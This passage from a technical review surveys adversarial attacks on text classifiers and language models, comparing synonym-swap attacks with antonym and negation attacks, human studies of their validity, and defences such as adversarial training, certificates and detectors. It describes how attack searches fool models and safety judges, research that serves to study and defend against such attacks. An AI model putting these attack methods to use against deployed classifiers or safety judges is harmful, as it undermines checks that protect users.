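| Antonym | 0.98 |
| Random common word | 0.90 |
| Synonym in a different sense | 0.63 |
| Another form of the same word | 0.43 |

Counter-fitting therefore solves the antonym problem but not the "race" problem. The last row also implies that a stricter limit favours swaps such as "recommends" for "recommend" over real synonyms.

Synonym attacks often replace a word with a synonym for the wrong sense. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym for "recommend", but not in the sense used in "I highly recommend it". PWWS, an attack that takes its replacements directly from WordNet, replaced 26,600 words in 4,140 news stories. Chiang and Lee found that about 75 percent of the replacements matched a different sense of the original word and only 20 percent matched the right one. Software assigned the senses, so these figures include its mistakes.

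Chiang and Lee call such swaps invalid because they lose the meaning, but many of them probably keep the label. "I highly urge it" is clumsy but not a complaint, and a sports story with several badly chosen words can still be about sport.

Chiang and Lee also tested the encoder that TextFooler uses to compare sentences by replacing between one and ten words in each news story. Stories with antonyms scored about as high as stories with synonyms. Even with random common words, the average similarity score stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, and attacks often set the threshold for accepting an edit at about 0.85 or lower. The encoder, itself a neural network, shows the same undersensitivity here that researchers look for in classifiers.

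Similarity scores give some evidence of whether an edit kept the correct label. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that people were more likely to accept a swap when either the word similarity or the sentence similarity was higher. But of the four attacks they studied, BAE had the strictest limit on sentence similarity and received the worst human ratings. A low score also doesn't prove that an undersensitivity attack changed the correct label, because a thorough paraphrase can have a low score and the same label.

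Grammar checkers also miss many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which the checker LanguageTool had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence. Even if checkers caught every error, grammar would be weak evidence about the label. For example, TextFooler's "A grates, lanky flick" is ungrammatical but still clearly negative.

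Researchers can now ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service that rewords texts for robustness tests, used Llama-3.3-70B to judge 313 pairs, with three verdicts on each. It also measured edit distance, because a judge could easily approve nearly identical texts. The edit distances show that the judge had real differences to assess, but not that its verdicts were right. Such verdicts call for caution because GPT-5.6 Sol gave high similarity scores to long documents with an added negation.

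The risk of wrong labels grows when an attack searches for edits that the judge will accept. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied language models that judge whether a chatbot's output is harmful. Under attack conditions, their accuracy fell to near chance, and much of the apparent success of some popular attacks came from judges marking harmless output as harmful. Comparing meanings is a different task, but a search through thousands of edits would also pick out those that a model misjudges when it compares meanings.

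### What happened when the constraints became stricter

The researchers who built the best-known attacks reported that their edits did not change the labels people gave. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler's edits also preserved meaning and grammar. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced an attack now known as GeneticAttack, reported that people classified its altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals.

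Morris and colleagues retested both attacks. They suspected that people would call two passages "similar" if only a few words differed, so they instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). In one case, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its prediction from positive to negative, which seems reasonable for the edited text.

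TFAdjusted keeps TextFooler's search but tightens its constraints. Its minimum similarity scores, based on human ratings, are 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and it uses LanguageTool to reject any edit that introduces a grammatical error. The table compares TextFooler with TFAdjusted in attacks on BERT.

| Test set | Meaning rating | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
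| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the drop in attack success. Without it, the success rate rose again to between 53 and 87 percent, while removing the grammar check added less than two points.

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Their figures support this, but the low attack success rates probably understate oversensitivity as defined here, because the strict limits discard many edits that would have kept the correct label, which is all the definition requires of an edit. Hauser and colleagues object that the limits also exclude word swaps that people accepted at lower similarity scores.

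Edits that pass TFAdjusted's checks are not always good English. Chiang and Lee noticed that TFAdjusted often just puts a verb in the wrong form, which the similarity limits favour and LanguageTool does not flag. Such edits are still good evidence of oversensitivity. When TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", BERT's prediction went from negative to positive, although no reader would think the sentiment had changed.

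Loose constraints had also distorted comparisons between attacks. When Morris and colleagues tested the search methods of TextFooler and GeneticAttack on MR under the same constraints, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often (95.0 versus 91.1 percent under TextFooler's constraints, and 12.0 versus 10.6 percent under the strict ones), but it needed more than 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's reported success rate had been higher than GeneticAttack's, which had seemed to show that its search was better.

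### How often do readers change their label?

Hauser and colleagues reached a much harsher conclusion than Morris and colleagues. They showed crowdworkers individual word swaps in a short stretch of text, with the changed word highlighted, and asked whether each swap preserved the meaning. The crowdworkers rated 24 percent of TextFooler's swaps above "somewhat agree", compared with 13 percent of PWWS's, 7 percent of BERT-ATTACK's and 3 percent of BAE's.

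Most attacks make several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every swap is. If q is the share of acceptable swaps and p(i) is the share of attacks that make i swaps, the share of valid attacks is roughly

p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

If each word swap has a 24 percent chance of being valid, an attack that makes three swaps has a 1.4 percent chance. The researchers use this calculation to estimate that between 96 and 99 percent of successful attacks fail to preserve the meaning. The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent, which they acknowledge is not true.

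In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label reviews as positive or negative. The reviews included originals and versions altered by nine attacks, and people did not see the two versions side by side. They gave the original label to 88.8 percent of the unaltered reviews and 71.9 percent of the altered ones.

TextFooler's reviews scored 85.9 percent, not significantly below the originals. TextFooler therefore nearly always passes this test of the label, though it almost always fails Hauser and colleagues' test of meaning. The two studies used partly different texts, but the results surely differ mainly because one tested whether edits kept the meaning and the other tested whether they kept the label, which is what counts for an oversensitivity attack.

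Other attacks did much worse. People chose the original label only 55.4 percent of the time for BAE and CLARE, little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, and 71.1 percent of the time for BERT-ATTACK. All three attacks rely on a masked language model, whose suggestions may reverse the opinion in the text.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the edits changed people's understanding of 28 percent of the altered texts. This estimate is too high, because people also disagreed with the recorded label on 11 percent of the unaltered reviews. Subtracting that 11 percent leaves about 17 percentage points due to the edits.

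In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) measured how readable the output of six attacks was and how much of the original content it kept. They adjusted the attacks to lower the classifier's accuracy by about the same amount, since a weak attack can easily produce readable text. With accuracy on short Yelp reviews down to between 72 and 78 percent, word overlap with the originals was 89 out of 100 for TextFooler, 80 for HotFlip and 41 for a method called TYC. The other three attacks, which shift the embeddings and then pick the nearest real words, scored below 5 and produced mostly word salad. A version of BERT trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable rated some of this text highly, so Xu and colleagues had to find another measure of fluency.

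Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate only the three best attacks. On the short reviews, only TextFooler produced reasonable paraphrases. They conclude that all the methods tend to "cheat" by reversing the sentiment of the original. Their results only partly support this, because agreement with the original sentiment rose for TextFooler and HotFlip as the attacks became stronger. The sample was also small, with 50 texts for each attack at each strength. Their argument that only people can judge whether an edit kept the correct label is more convincing than their claim about cheating.

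### How suspicious do altered texts look?

Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants judged 60.3 percent of the attacked reviews to be computer-altered, compared with 21.4 percent of the originals. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) replaced this yes-or-no question with a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text unaided) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Crowdworkers rated sentences from film reviews, most of them altered by one of four attacks.

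| Text | Mean suspicion |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 |
| GeneticAttack | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' misspellings | 2.55 |
| BAE | 2.68 |

All the average ratings were on the human side of 3. The ratings for GeneticAttack and TextFooler did not differ significantly from those for the originals, though the differences were close to significant. Raters often disagreed, and only 43 of the 315 sentences that three people rated received the same score from all three.

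Of the altered sentences, 27 percent scored 4 or 5, compared with Dyrmishi and colleagues' 60 percent. Tonni and colleagues suggest that the studies agree better if any score above 1 counts as suspicion, which raises the figure to 71 percent. But by that measure, people also suspected 61 percent of the originals, about three times the rate in the earlier study. The wording of the question evidently has a large effect, so these percentages are more useful for comparing attacks within one study than for predicting how many phishing emails people would suspect.

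How suspicious an edited sentence looks to people is almost unrelated to its similarity to the original. Eleven automatic measures of overlap or similarity had correlations with the human ratings of suspicion between −0.14 and 0.02, where 0 means no relationship. An attacker who wants to escape notice therefore needs a separate check for suspicion. Tonni and colleagues trained a program to predict the ratings and had TextFooler reject candidates predicted to look suspicious. In a small test that asked people which of two sentences a human had written, they chose the new version's sentence in 18 of 23 pairs.

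### Is robustness to word swaps too narrow?

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska object to both the goal and the quality of these attacks. Under the usual definition, a model is robust at a text x if f(x') = f(x) for every x' within a small distance ε of x. They argue that researchers borrowed this definition from work on images and that it covers very little of language. A model may give the same label to "the movie was good" and "the film was nice" but still fail on "an enjoyable thriller", which a few synonym swaps would not produce. The definition also requires a model to give "good" and "bad" the same label whenever the region around "good" includes "bad", even though one of those labels would be wrong.

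Their alternative, semantic robustness, starts from a linguistic rule such as negation. The rule turns a text into a set of new texts that still make sense for the task and have known labels. If p is the model's ordinary performance, p' its performance on the new texts and τ a small tolerance, the model is robust to the rule when

average p' ≥ p − τ.

The measure is whether the model's prediction is correct after the edit, not whether it stayed the same, so an editing rule may either keep the correct label or reverse it. One definition therefore covers both oversensitivity and undersensitivity.

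La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested models on sentences built from templates, such as "It is false that this thriller movie is very good". Small networks that scored about 90 percent on ordinary film reviews got only 40 to 48 percent of the negated ones right. Training that guarantees a constant answer near each word did not reliably help. One type of network stayed at around 40 percent, while another improved from 38 to between 47 and 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. BERT scored 79 percent.

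Word swaps are a narrow test, but they can still expose a real fault. A model that changes its label when "film" becomes "films" is wrong, however well it handles negation. Passing the test shows only that the model resists those swaps. Word swaps also have a practical advantage, because a fixed list of synonyms gives a finite set of altered texts that software can search for the worst case, whereas nobody can list every way to negate a sentence. The worst case matters because an average over the sentences a rule generates can hide the one an attacker would choose.

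La Malfa and Kwiatkowska concede that their notion is harder to implement but show that it can include word swaps as one rule among many. Their templates also rest on assumptions about the label. The researchers count "not" followed by an intensifier and a negative word as positive, but many readers would take "This horror movie is not extremely bad" as faint praise at most. The two notions therefore work better together, and someone still has to decide what the label should be.

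### Tests that people write

People who write tests by hand decide how the model should respond before anyone runs it. CheckList, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, includes two relevant kinds of test. An invariance test checks for oversensitivity by making a change that should not affect the prediction, such as naming a different city in a complaint about an airline. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a certain direction. For example, adding "The staff were rude" to a review should not make the prediction more positive.

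Directional tests can reveal undersensitivity, but only when the edit should reverse the label or at least noticeably change its probability. Adding a complaint to an already very negative review, for example, should not change the label, so an unchanged output does not show a fault.

Counterfactually edited data addresses undersensitivity more directly. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* describes how Kaushik and colleagues had people rewrite film reviews and NLI examples to fit a different label while keeping most of the original text. Words that only happen to appear often with the old label stay in place, so a model that relies on them will keep its old prediction. For contrast sets, from Gardner and colleagues, experts who know a dataset's weaknesses make small changes to its test examples, which usually change the correct label.

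| Test | Mainly looks for | What it gives up against automatic search |
|---|---|---|
| CheckList invariance test | Oversensitivity | It tries only the harmless changes that its author thought of |
| CheckList directional test | Undersensitivity, or a response in the wrong direction | It often predicts a direction and not an exact label |
| Contrast set | Mostly undersensitivity | Expert time limits the number of examples |
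| Counterfactually edited data | Undersensitivity | Each text needs a human rewrite, and nobody looks for the version that fools a particular model |

None of these tests is designed to find the inputs a given model handles worst. Welbl and colleagues' search could try 7,680 versions of one question, while an expert might write a handful. A model that passes a contrast set may therefore still fail against an attacker. But when a model fails one of these tests, it has usually made a real error, because a person chose the label for the edited text.

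Researchers can also combine automatic search with human judgement. For AddSent, Jia and Liang had crowdworkers vet the distracting sentences. This keeps some of the power of a search while having people, rather than a similarity score, judge whether the correct answer has stayed the same.

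## Does training against one attack make a model weaker to the other?

Training a classifier to resist oversensitivity attacks can make it more vulnerable to undersensitivity attacks, although not every defence has this effect. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter the training texts as an attacker would and teach the model to give them their original labels. This is sound as long as the edits don't change the correct label. When they do, the training teaches the model to ignore changes that matter.

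### How the conflict arises

Suppose a defender trains a model to give one label to every text within distance ε of an original text x. Let ε\*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest text with a different correct label. If ε is smaller than ε\*(x), every text in the region has the same correct label, so the training does no harm there. Otherwise, the region contains a text with a different correct label, and a model that labels x correctly and gives the same label throughout the region must mislabel that text.

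Choosing a small ε avoids this error, but it may leave the model open to larger edits that keep the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues describe a distance as aligned with the oracle if texts with the same correct label are always closer than texts with a different one:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x).

The number of changed words does not reliably show whether the correct label has changed. Changing two words in "The film was good" can give "The movie was great", which has the same label, while changing one word can give "The film was bad", which has the opposite label. A defender who requires a constant answer within two changed words, to cover "The movie was great", also forces the model to call "The film was bad" positive. A limit of one word causes the same error without covering "The movie was great", and a limit of zero avoids the error but gives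 no protection.

Every practical distance probably has this fault, since an aligned one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. But the conflict comes from the choice of region, and a perfect classifier would resist both attacks. Jacobsen and colleagues make a related point about linear models, which multiply the input by a matrix. The matrix's largest singular value limits how much a small change in the input can alter the output, its smallest determines whether some changes barely alter it, and the two values can vary independently.

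### What happened with images

The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues described a defence that turns every pixel fully black or fully white before classifying the picture, so small changes in brightness rarely matter. But pictures that a person would read as a one and a four can become identical after this step, so the classifier has to give them the same label.

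Tramèr and colleagues tested networks trained to resist attacks. For each picture of a digit, their program found the nearest picture of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the first picture to resemble the second. Forty people labelled the altered pictures. The next table shows how often each network agreed with the new label on pictures where the alteration changed people's label. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

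| Change to the picture | Undefended network | Five defended networks |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (26 on average) | 80% | 27–58% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0–19% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 51% | 8–27% |

The size of the gap depends partly on the undefended network. In Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 paper, the undefended network agreed with people on only 54 percent of the pictures with a few changed pixels, and two of the five defended networks did slightly better. Tramèr and colleagues also compared defended networks with each other, which doesn't depend on the undefended network. They trained a series of networks to resist larger and larger changes, and agreement with people fell as the protected distance grew. Even networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to undersensitivity attacks than undefended ones.

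Their most striking result came from a network whose developers had proved that, for 87 percent of the test pictures, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make it give a digit other than the original label. The network's answers matched people's on about 60 percent of 100 automatically altered pictures within that limit, and on 12 percent of 50 pictures altered by hand, which is about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the original label even for pictures that no longer showed the original digit.

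Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the dataset contains few images that fall between one digit and another. A network can therefore rely on a feature that predicts the label in the data but doesn't define it. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST and is hard to change within the permitted limit. Tramèr and colleagues construct a toy task in which the feature that defines the label has a size of 0.5 and a second feature that nearly always agrees with it has a size of 1. Training against changes of up to 0.99 favours the second feature, because such changes can reverse the first but not the second.

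They also tried training on rotated and shifted digits, which should discourage reliance on such features. The networks agreed with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) had more success training on both kinds of altered picture at once, which made networks relatively robust to both. Training on one kind and then the other worked less well. The study used labels from people because the earlier algorithm for making undersensitivity examples did not label them correctly.

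Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) blame the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. They built a network that keeps all the information in a picture and separates the part used for classification from the rest. Training penalises the network whenever a second classifier can predict the label from the unused part. This pushes the network to use all the evidence about the label, without requiring anyone to list the edits it should respond to.

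### The same test on text

Chen and colleagues tested whether the conflict also occurs in text, using BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and on pairs of questions that may be duplicates. They compared normal training with two defences against synonym attacks. SAFER randomly replaces words with listed synonyms throughout training, without checking whether the replacements fool the model. A2T is more traditional adversarial training, which trains the model on successful attacks. Each cell below gives the synonym attack's success rate (oversensitivity), then the antonym attack's (undersensitivity).

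| Training | MultiNLI, BERT | MultiNLI, RoBERTa | Duplicates, BERT | Duplicates, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6% / 57.5% | 30.9% / 55.9% | 21.2% / 44.9% | 18.9% / 40.5% |
| A2T | 21.7% / 56.5% | 19.8% / 56.8% | 14.7% / 36.3% | 13.0% / 42.4% |
| SAFER | 10.6% / 63.3% | 10.0% / 67.2% | 4.8% / 50.1% | 4.9% / 46.1% |

SAFER made synonym attacks much less successful and antonym attacks more successful in all four cases. The success rate of antonym attacks rose by 5 to 11 percentage points, considerably less than the rate for synonym attacks fell. The success rate of antonym attacks on BERT also rose on two other datasets, from 69.9 to 72.1 percent on SNLI and from 67.8 to 77.2 percent on a small set of paraphrases. Accuracy on ordinary text changed little, so a developer who checked only accuracy and synonym attacks would have seen an improvement with almost no downside.

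Chen and colleagues say that both defences make models more vulnerable to antonym attacks, but their figures support this only for SAFER. With A2T, the antonym success rate rose by one or two points for RoBERTa and fell for BERT, by almost nine points on duplicate questions. One explanation is that A2T reduces the model's sensitivity to word changes less than SAFER does, since it also protects less against synonym attacks. The batch-size experiments fit this explanation. When SAFER used smaller batches, synonym attacks succeeded less often and antonym attacks more often.

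The trade-off also depended on the kind of undersensitivity attack. When the researchers added or removed a negation instead of using an antonym, SAFER increased the attack's success on duplicate questions but had no significant effect on MultiNLI. They chose both tasks because replacing a word with its opposite is likely to change the relationship between two sentences. Topic classification might give different results, because changing "won" to "lost" in a sports story usually doesn't change its topic.

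Some of the measured rise may come from correct predictions. In cases like the weather example, the antonym leaves the correct label unchanged, so a model that has learned to ignore irrelevant words is right to keep its answer. People would need to label the edited texts to measure how much of the rise came from such cases.

The mechanism is also less certain than with images. Training on a list of true synonyms need not cause errors on antonyms, because the list contains none. But SAFER's synonyms for each word were its nearest neighbours in the GloVe word embeddings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Any antonyms among these neighbours would have trained the model to keep its prediction under the same changes that the antonym test makes. Training may also have made the model less sensitive to individual words in general. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

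### Training on synonyms and antonyms together

Chen and colleagues propose Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT) to reduce the conflict. For each training text x, BAT creates one version, xₛ, with synonyms and another, xₐ, with an antonym. Training then moves the model's internal representation of xₛ closer to that of x and the representation of xₐ farther away.

Let d be the distance between two representations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pairwise form of BAT adds this quantity to the ordinary training loss:

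α × d(x, xₛ) + β × max(0, m − d(x, xₐ)).

The first part grows as the synonym version moves away from the original. The second part penalises an antonym version that is closer than the margin m. The weights α and β set the importance of each part. The triplet form compares the two distances directly:

λ × max(0, d(x, xₛ) + m − d(x, xₐ)).

This penalty is zero only when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least m. Suppose the distance is 0.10 for the synonym version and 0.15 for the antonym version, with a margin of 1 and all weights set to 1. These figures are invented, except for the margin. Both forms give a penalty of 0.95. If training changes the distances to 0.05 and 0.80, both penalties fall to 0.25.

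Chen and colleagues found that a margin of 1 worked best. This is also the largest possible distance, so neither expression inside the brackets can fall below zero, and the two formulas differ only in their weights. The results below are for the triplet form.

| Task and model | Synonym attack, normal training → BAT | Antonym attack, normal training → BAT |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, BERT | 36.6% → 25.7% | 57.5% → 34.3% |
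| MultiNLI, RoBERTa | 30.9% → 27.5% | 55.9% → 33.0% |
| Duplicates, BERT | 21.2% → 15.7% | 44.9% → 16.2% |
| Duplicates, RoBERTa | 18.9% → 16.9% | 40.5% → 13.0% |

BAT reduced the success rates of both attacks in every case, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The pairwise form did the same but was slightly less effective against antonyms on these tasks. Neither form matched SAFER against synonyms. The trade-off also appeared within BAT. Giving more weight to the pull on synonym versions made antonym attacks more successful, and giving more weight to the push on antonym versions made synonym attacks slightly more successful.

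The antonym results may overstate the model's understanding. BAT pushes an altered text away from the original but does not train the model on the new correct label. On MultiNLI, the attack would count as a failure even if the model switched from entailment to neutral when the correct label was contradiction. BAT also pushes away antonym versions whose correct label has not changed, which could teach the model to change its prediction when it should not. Because the training and the attack both took antonyms from WordNet, the gains may not extend to negations or changed names.

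### Training against undersensitivity

Other researchers started from the opposite side and trained models to notice changes in meaning. Niu and Bansal could not simply add negated conversations to the training data of their dialogue models, because they had no correct reply to pair with each one. They did know that the old reply should become less likely. For an original conversation s, an altered conversation a and the human reply t to the original, they added the penalty

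max(0, M + ln P(t | a) − ln P(t | s)).

The margin M is 0.1, so the penalty falls to zero once the reply is about 1.1 times as probable after the original conversation as after the altered one.

After training on negations, the VHRED model's F1 score for technical verbs fell from 6.06 to 5.01 on negated conversations, where a lower score is better. Its score on ordinary conversations did not change significantly. The other model, trained partly by reinforcement learning, improved on ordinary conversations from 5.67 to 6.10. But people preferred the retrained VHRED's replies in only 34 percent of comparisons, and the original's in 41 percent.

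Niu and Bansal also trained models on paraphrases and other harmless edits, which made the models better at handling both the edits and ordinary conversations. But they tested each retrained model only on ordinary conversations and the kind of edit it had trained on, so the experiments do not show whether learning to notice negation made a model more vulnerable to paraphrases.

Welbl and colleagues tried two ways of adding their altered questions to BERT's training, with "unanswerable" as the correct label. Data augmentation swaps names at random, while adversarial training searches for swaps that currently fool the model. The table shows the results on SQuAD2.0 when the attack uses its largest search.

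| Training | Undersensitivity attack success | F1, answerable questions | F1, unanswerable questions | F1, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Data augmentation | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| Adversarial training | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Data augmentation left the overall score unchanged because it lowered the score on answerable questions by almost five points and raised the score on unanswerable ones by a similar amount. The model was probably rejecting too many questions. Adversarial training prevented fewer attacks but barely lowered the score on answerable questions, so it may suit an application in which refusing a reasonable question is a serious problem.

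Both defences also reduced successful attacks that used names absent from training, so the protection did not depend on memorising the training names. With the new names, attacks succeeded on 51.7 percent of questions after normal training, 20.7 percent after data augmentation and 23.8 percent after adversarial training. Adversarial training came much closer to data augmentation here than it had with the training names.

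This training also helped against an oversensitivity attack. Data augmentation raised BERT's F1 score on AddOneSent from 74.9 to 76.5, in addition to the gain on AddSent described earlier, so irrelevant sentences distracted the model less often. Both gains make sense if the model had learned to use more of the question when choosing an answer. They suggest that improving one kind of robustness doesn't always reduce the other, although neither test measures sensitivity to paraphrases of the question.

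Another experiment supports this explanation. Welbl and colleagues trained a smaller BERT on passages that contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number for a "how many" question, so it could ignore the rest of the question. They then tested it on passages with several possible answers. Data augmentation raised the F1 score from 63.1 to 66.6 for people, from 58.2 to 65.6 for dates and from 48.0 to 58.9 for numbers. These scores were still well below the 78 to 82 that a normal BERT reached when its training passages resembled the test passages.

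### What can a certificate guarantee?

A defence that withstands known attacks may still fail against an attack with a better search method. A certificate rules this out for a particular text by proving that no edit of a stated kind can change the prediction.

Huang, Stanforth and Welbl (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, certify classifiers against synonym and character substitutions. Trying every combination would take far too long, so the method works with ranges:

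1. It finds the lowest and highest value that the permitted substitutions can give each number representing the text.
2. It calculates the lowest and highest values that each layer of the network could then produce.
3. It issues a certificate if the lowest possible score for the predicted label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

The ranges can include values the network would not produce, so a text without a certificate may still be safe. Huang and colleagues changed the training loss to make models easier to verify, which greatly increased the share of texts with certificates and had little effect on ordinary accuracy.

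A certificate for substitutions does not cover a text with an added word. *CERT-ED* (2024) covers inserted, deleted and substituted words by classifying many copies of a text, each with words deleted at random, and taking a vote. Suppose the method deletes each word with probability p, and a share s of the copies receives the label "positive". If an attacker inserts one word, a copy loses that word again with probability p, and it then looks just like a copy of the original text. The positive share for the edited text is therefore at least

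p × s.

If p = 0.9 and s = 0.95 (invented figures), the share stays above 0.855, so "positive" is certain to win the vote when there are two labels.

This calculation is the same for every inserted word, including "not". If the original text is "The film was good", the certificate guarantees that the classifier will also label "The film was not good" positive. The certificate against oversensitivity therefore proves an undersensitivity error, as with the altered digits. *Text-CRS* (2023) certifies predictions against deleted words, so it would prove the same kind of error if a certified deletion turned "The plot is not dull" into "The plot is dull".

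The danger is greatest for short texts, because a long review usually gives its opinion more than once. *AdaptDel* (2025) adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text. It certifies predictions against considerably more edits than *CERT-ED*, but its ordinary accuracy is slightly lower. Certifying against more edits is an improvement only if those edits leave the correct label unchanged, which these methods do not check.

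A certificate against undersensitivity needs a different property. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, require that a natural language inference model never becomes more confident in its prediction when words disappear:

P(ŷ | x') ≤ P(ŷ | x) for every x' made by deleting words from x.

This rules out cases like the question about Tesla, where the model became more confident as the question shrank to one word. After suitable training, the same range-based method verified the property for 18.4 percent of SNLI test examples, compared with 2.8 percent after standard training.

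The guarantee is much weaker than its name might suggest. A model can satisfy it and still keep its prediction when almost all of the text has been removed, as long as its confidence does not rise. The guarantee also does not cover antonyms, negations or changed names. A model can have both this guarantee and a certificate like that of *Text-CRS*, because its confidence can fall without changing its prediction. A full counterpart to the substitution certificates would have to prove that the prediction changes after every edit that changes the correct label, and nobody has a complete list of those edits.

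### Apparent robustness from badly scaled confidence

A defence can also seem to work when it has only made the attack's search harder. Raina and colleagues show this with temperature, a number T that divides a model's raw scores before the model converts them into probabilities. If the raw scores for two labels are 3 and 1, the probability of the first label is 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.999999998 at T = 0.1. The prediction is the same at both temperatures. But attacks such as TextFooler look for small drops in probability, and at the lower temperature these drops are almost too small to detect.

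They applied this change to a film review classifier without retraining it. Its accuracy under TextFooler seemed to rise from 17.8 to 54.4 percent, although its predicted label for every text stayed the same. They then rescaled the probabilities to match how often the model was right, searched for attacks on that version, and tried those attacks on the overconfident model. Its accuracy fell back to 17.8 percent.

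Some adversarial training methods cause the same overconfidence by accident. One method appeared to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 56.5 percent, but accuracy was only 18.4 percent after rescaling. Raina and colleagues recommend rescaling in every test of robustness. Chen and colleagues' synonym attack also ranks words by their effect on the model, so rescaling would help show how much of SAFER's apparent protection is real.

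Some of the improvement from training remains after rescaling. Training with a very high temperature of 200 still raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8 to 26.8 percent, and lowered ordinary accuracy by one point. Training on misspelled texts raised accuracy under misspelling attacks from 20.1 to 37.4 percent, but only from 17.8 to 22.4 percent under TextFooler. Protection against one oversensitivity attack may carry over poorly even to another oversensitivity attack.

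### Detecting altered texts

A detector tries to recognise attacked texts without changing the classifier. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2026) hide up to 20 important words one at a time and measure how far the classifier's representation of the text moves. The average movement was about twice as large for texts altered by oversensitivity attacks as for ordinary texts. A small network then uses the pattern of movements to decide whether a text has been attacked.

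When gradients were used to choose the words, the detector averaged about 88 percent accuracy over 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack. Tuck and Verma describe its accuracy as over 85 percent, but five combinations fell below that, all involving BERT-ATTACK. The detector usually worked on attacks it had not trained on. The one clear exception was when it trained on character edits and was tested on BERT-ATTACK, where its F1 score was only 0.65.

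These tests used equal numbers of ordinary and attacked texts, but attacks may be rare in real use. If 1 percent of messages are attacks and a detector correctly classifies 90 percent of attacks and 90 percent of ordinary messages, only about 8 percent of the messages it flags will be attacks.

Every attacked text in these tests changed the classifier's prediction, so even a high detection rate does not show whether GPS can detect undersensitivity attacks. It may well miss them, because it flags texts with unusually unstable representations, while undersensitivity attacks tend to use edits that barely affect the model.

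### Defences for large language models

Recent work on language models also tends to address one side of the problem. *CDAE* (2026) explicitly trains representations to stay stable under meaning-preserving edits. This resembles the half of BAT that pulls synonym versions together. Testing it with antonyms or negations would show whether it has the same side effect as SAFER. The review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that robust models capture fewer fine distinctions, and that defending against one class of attack sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to others.

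Work on negation also studies undersensitivity. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared prompts with and without a negation. Most models were almost perfect on the positive prompts, and all did significantly worse on the negated ones. As in the earlier experiments on Gemma, the models reacted internally to the negation, but often too weakly to change the answer. A defence may therefore only need to strengthen that reaction.

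*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* proposes a training objective of this kind. It pushes the model further from its original answer when the model was more confident in that answer, because models repeat confident answers most often. The training reduced negation failures and harmed the models' general abilities less than standard fine-tuning did. General ability tests are useful for finding side effects, but they do not measure whether a harmless rewording now changes the model's answer more often. Measuring this would require running both kinds of attack before and after the training, as Chen and colleagues did with BERT and RoBERTa.
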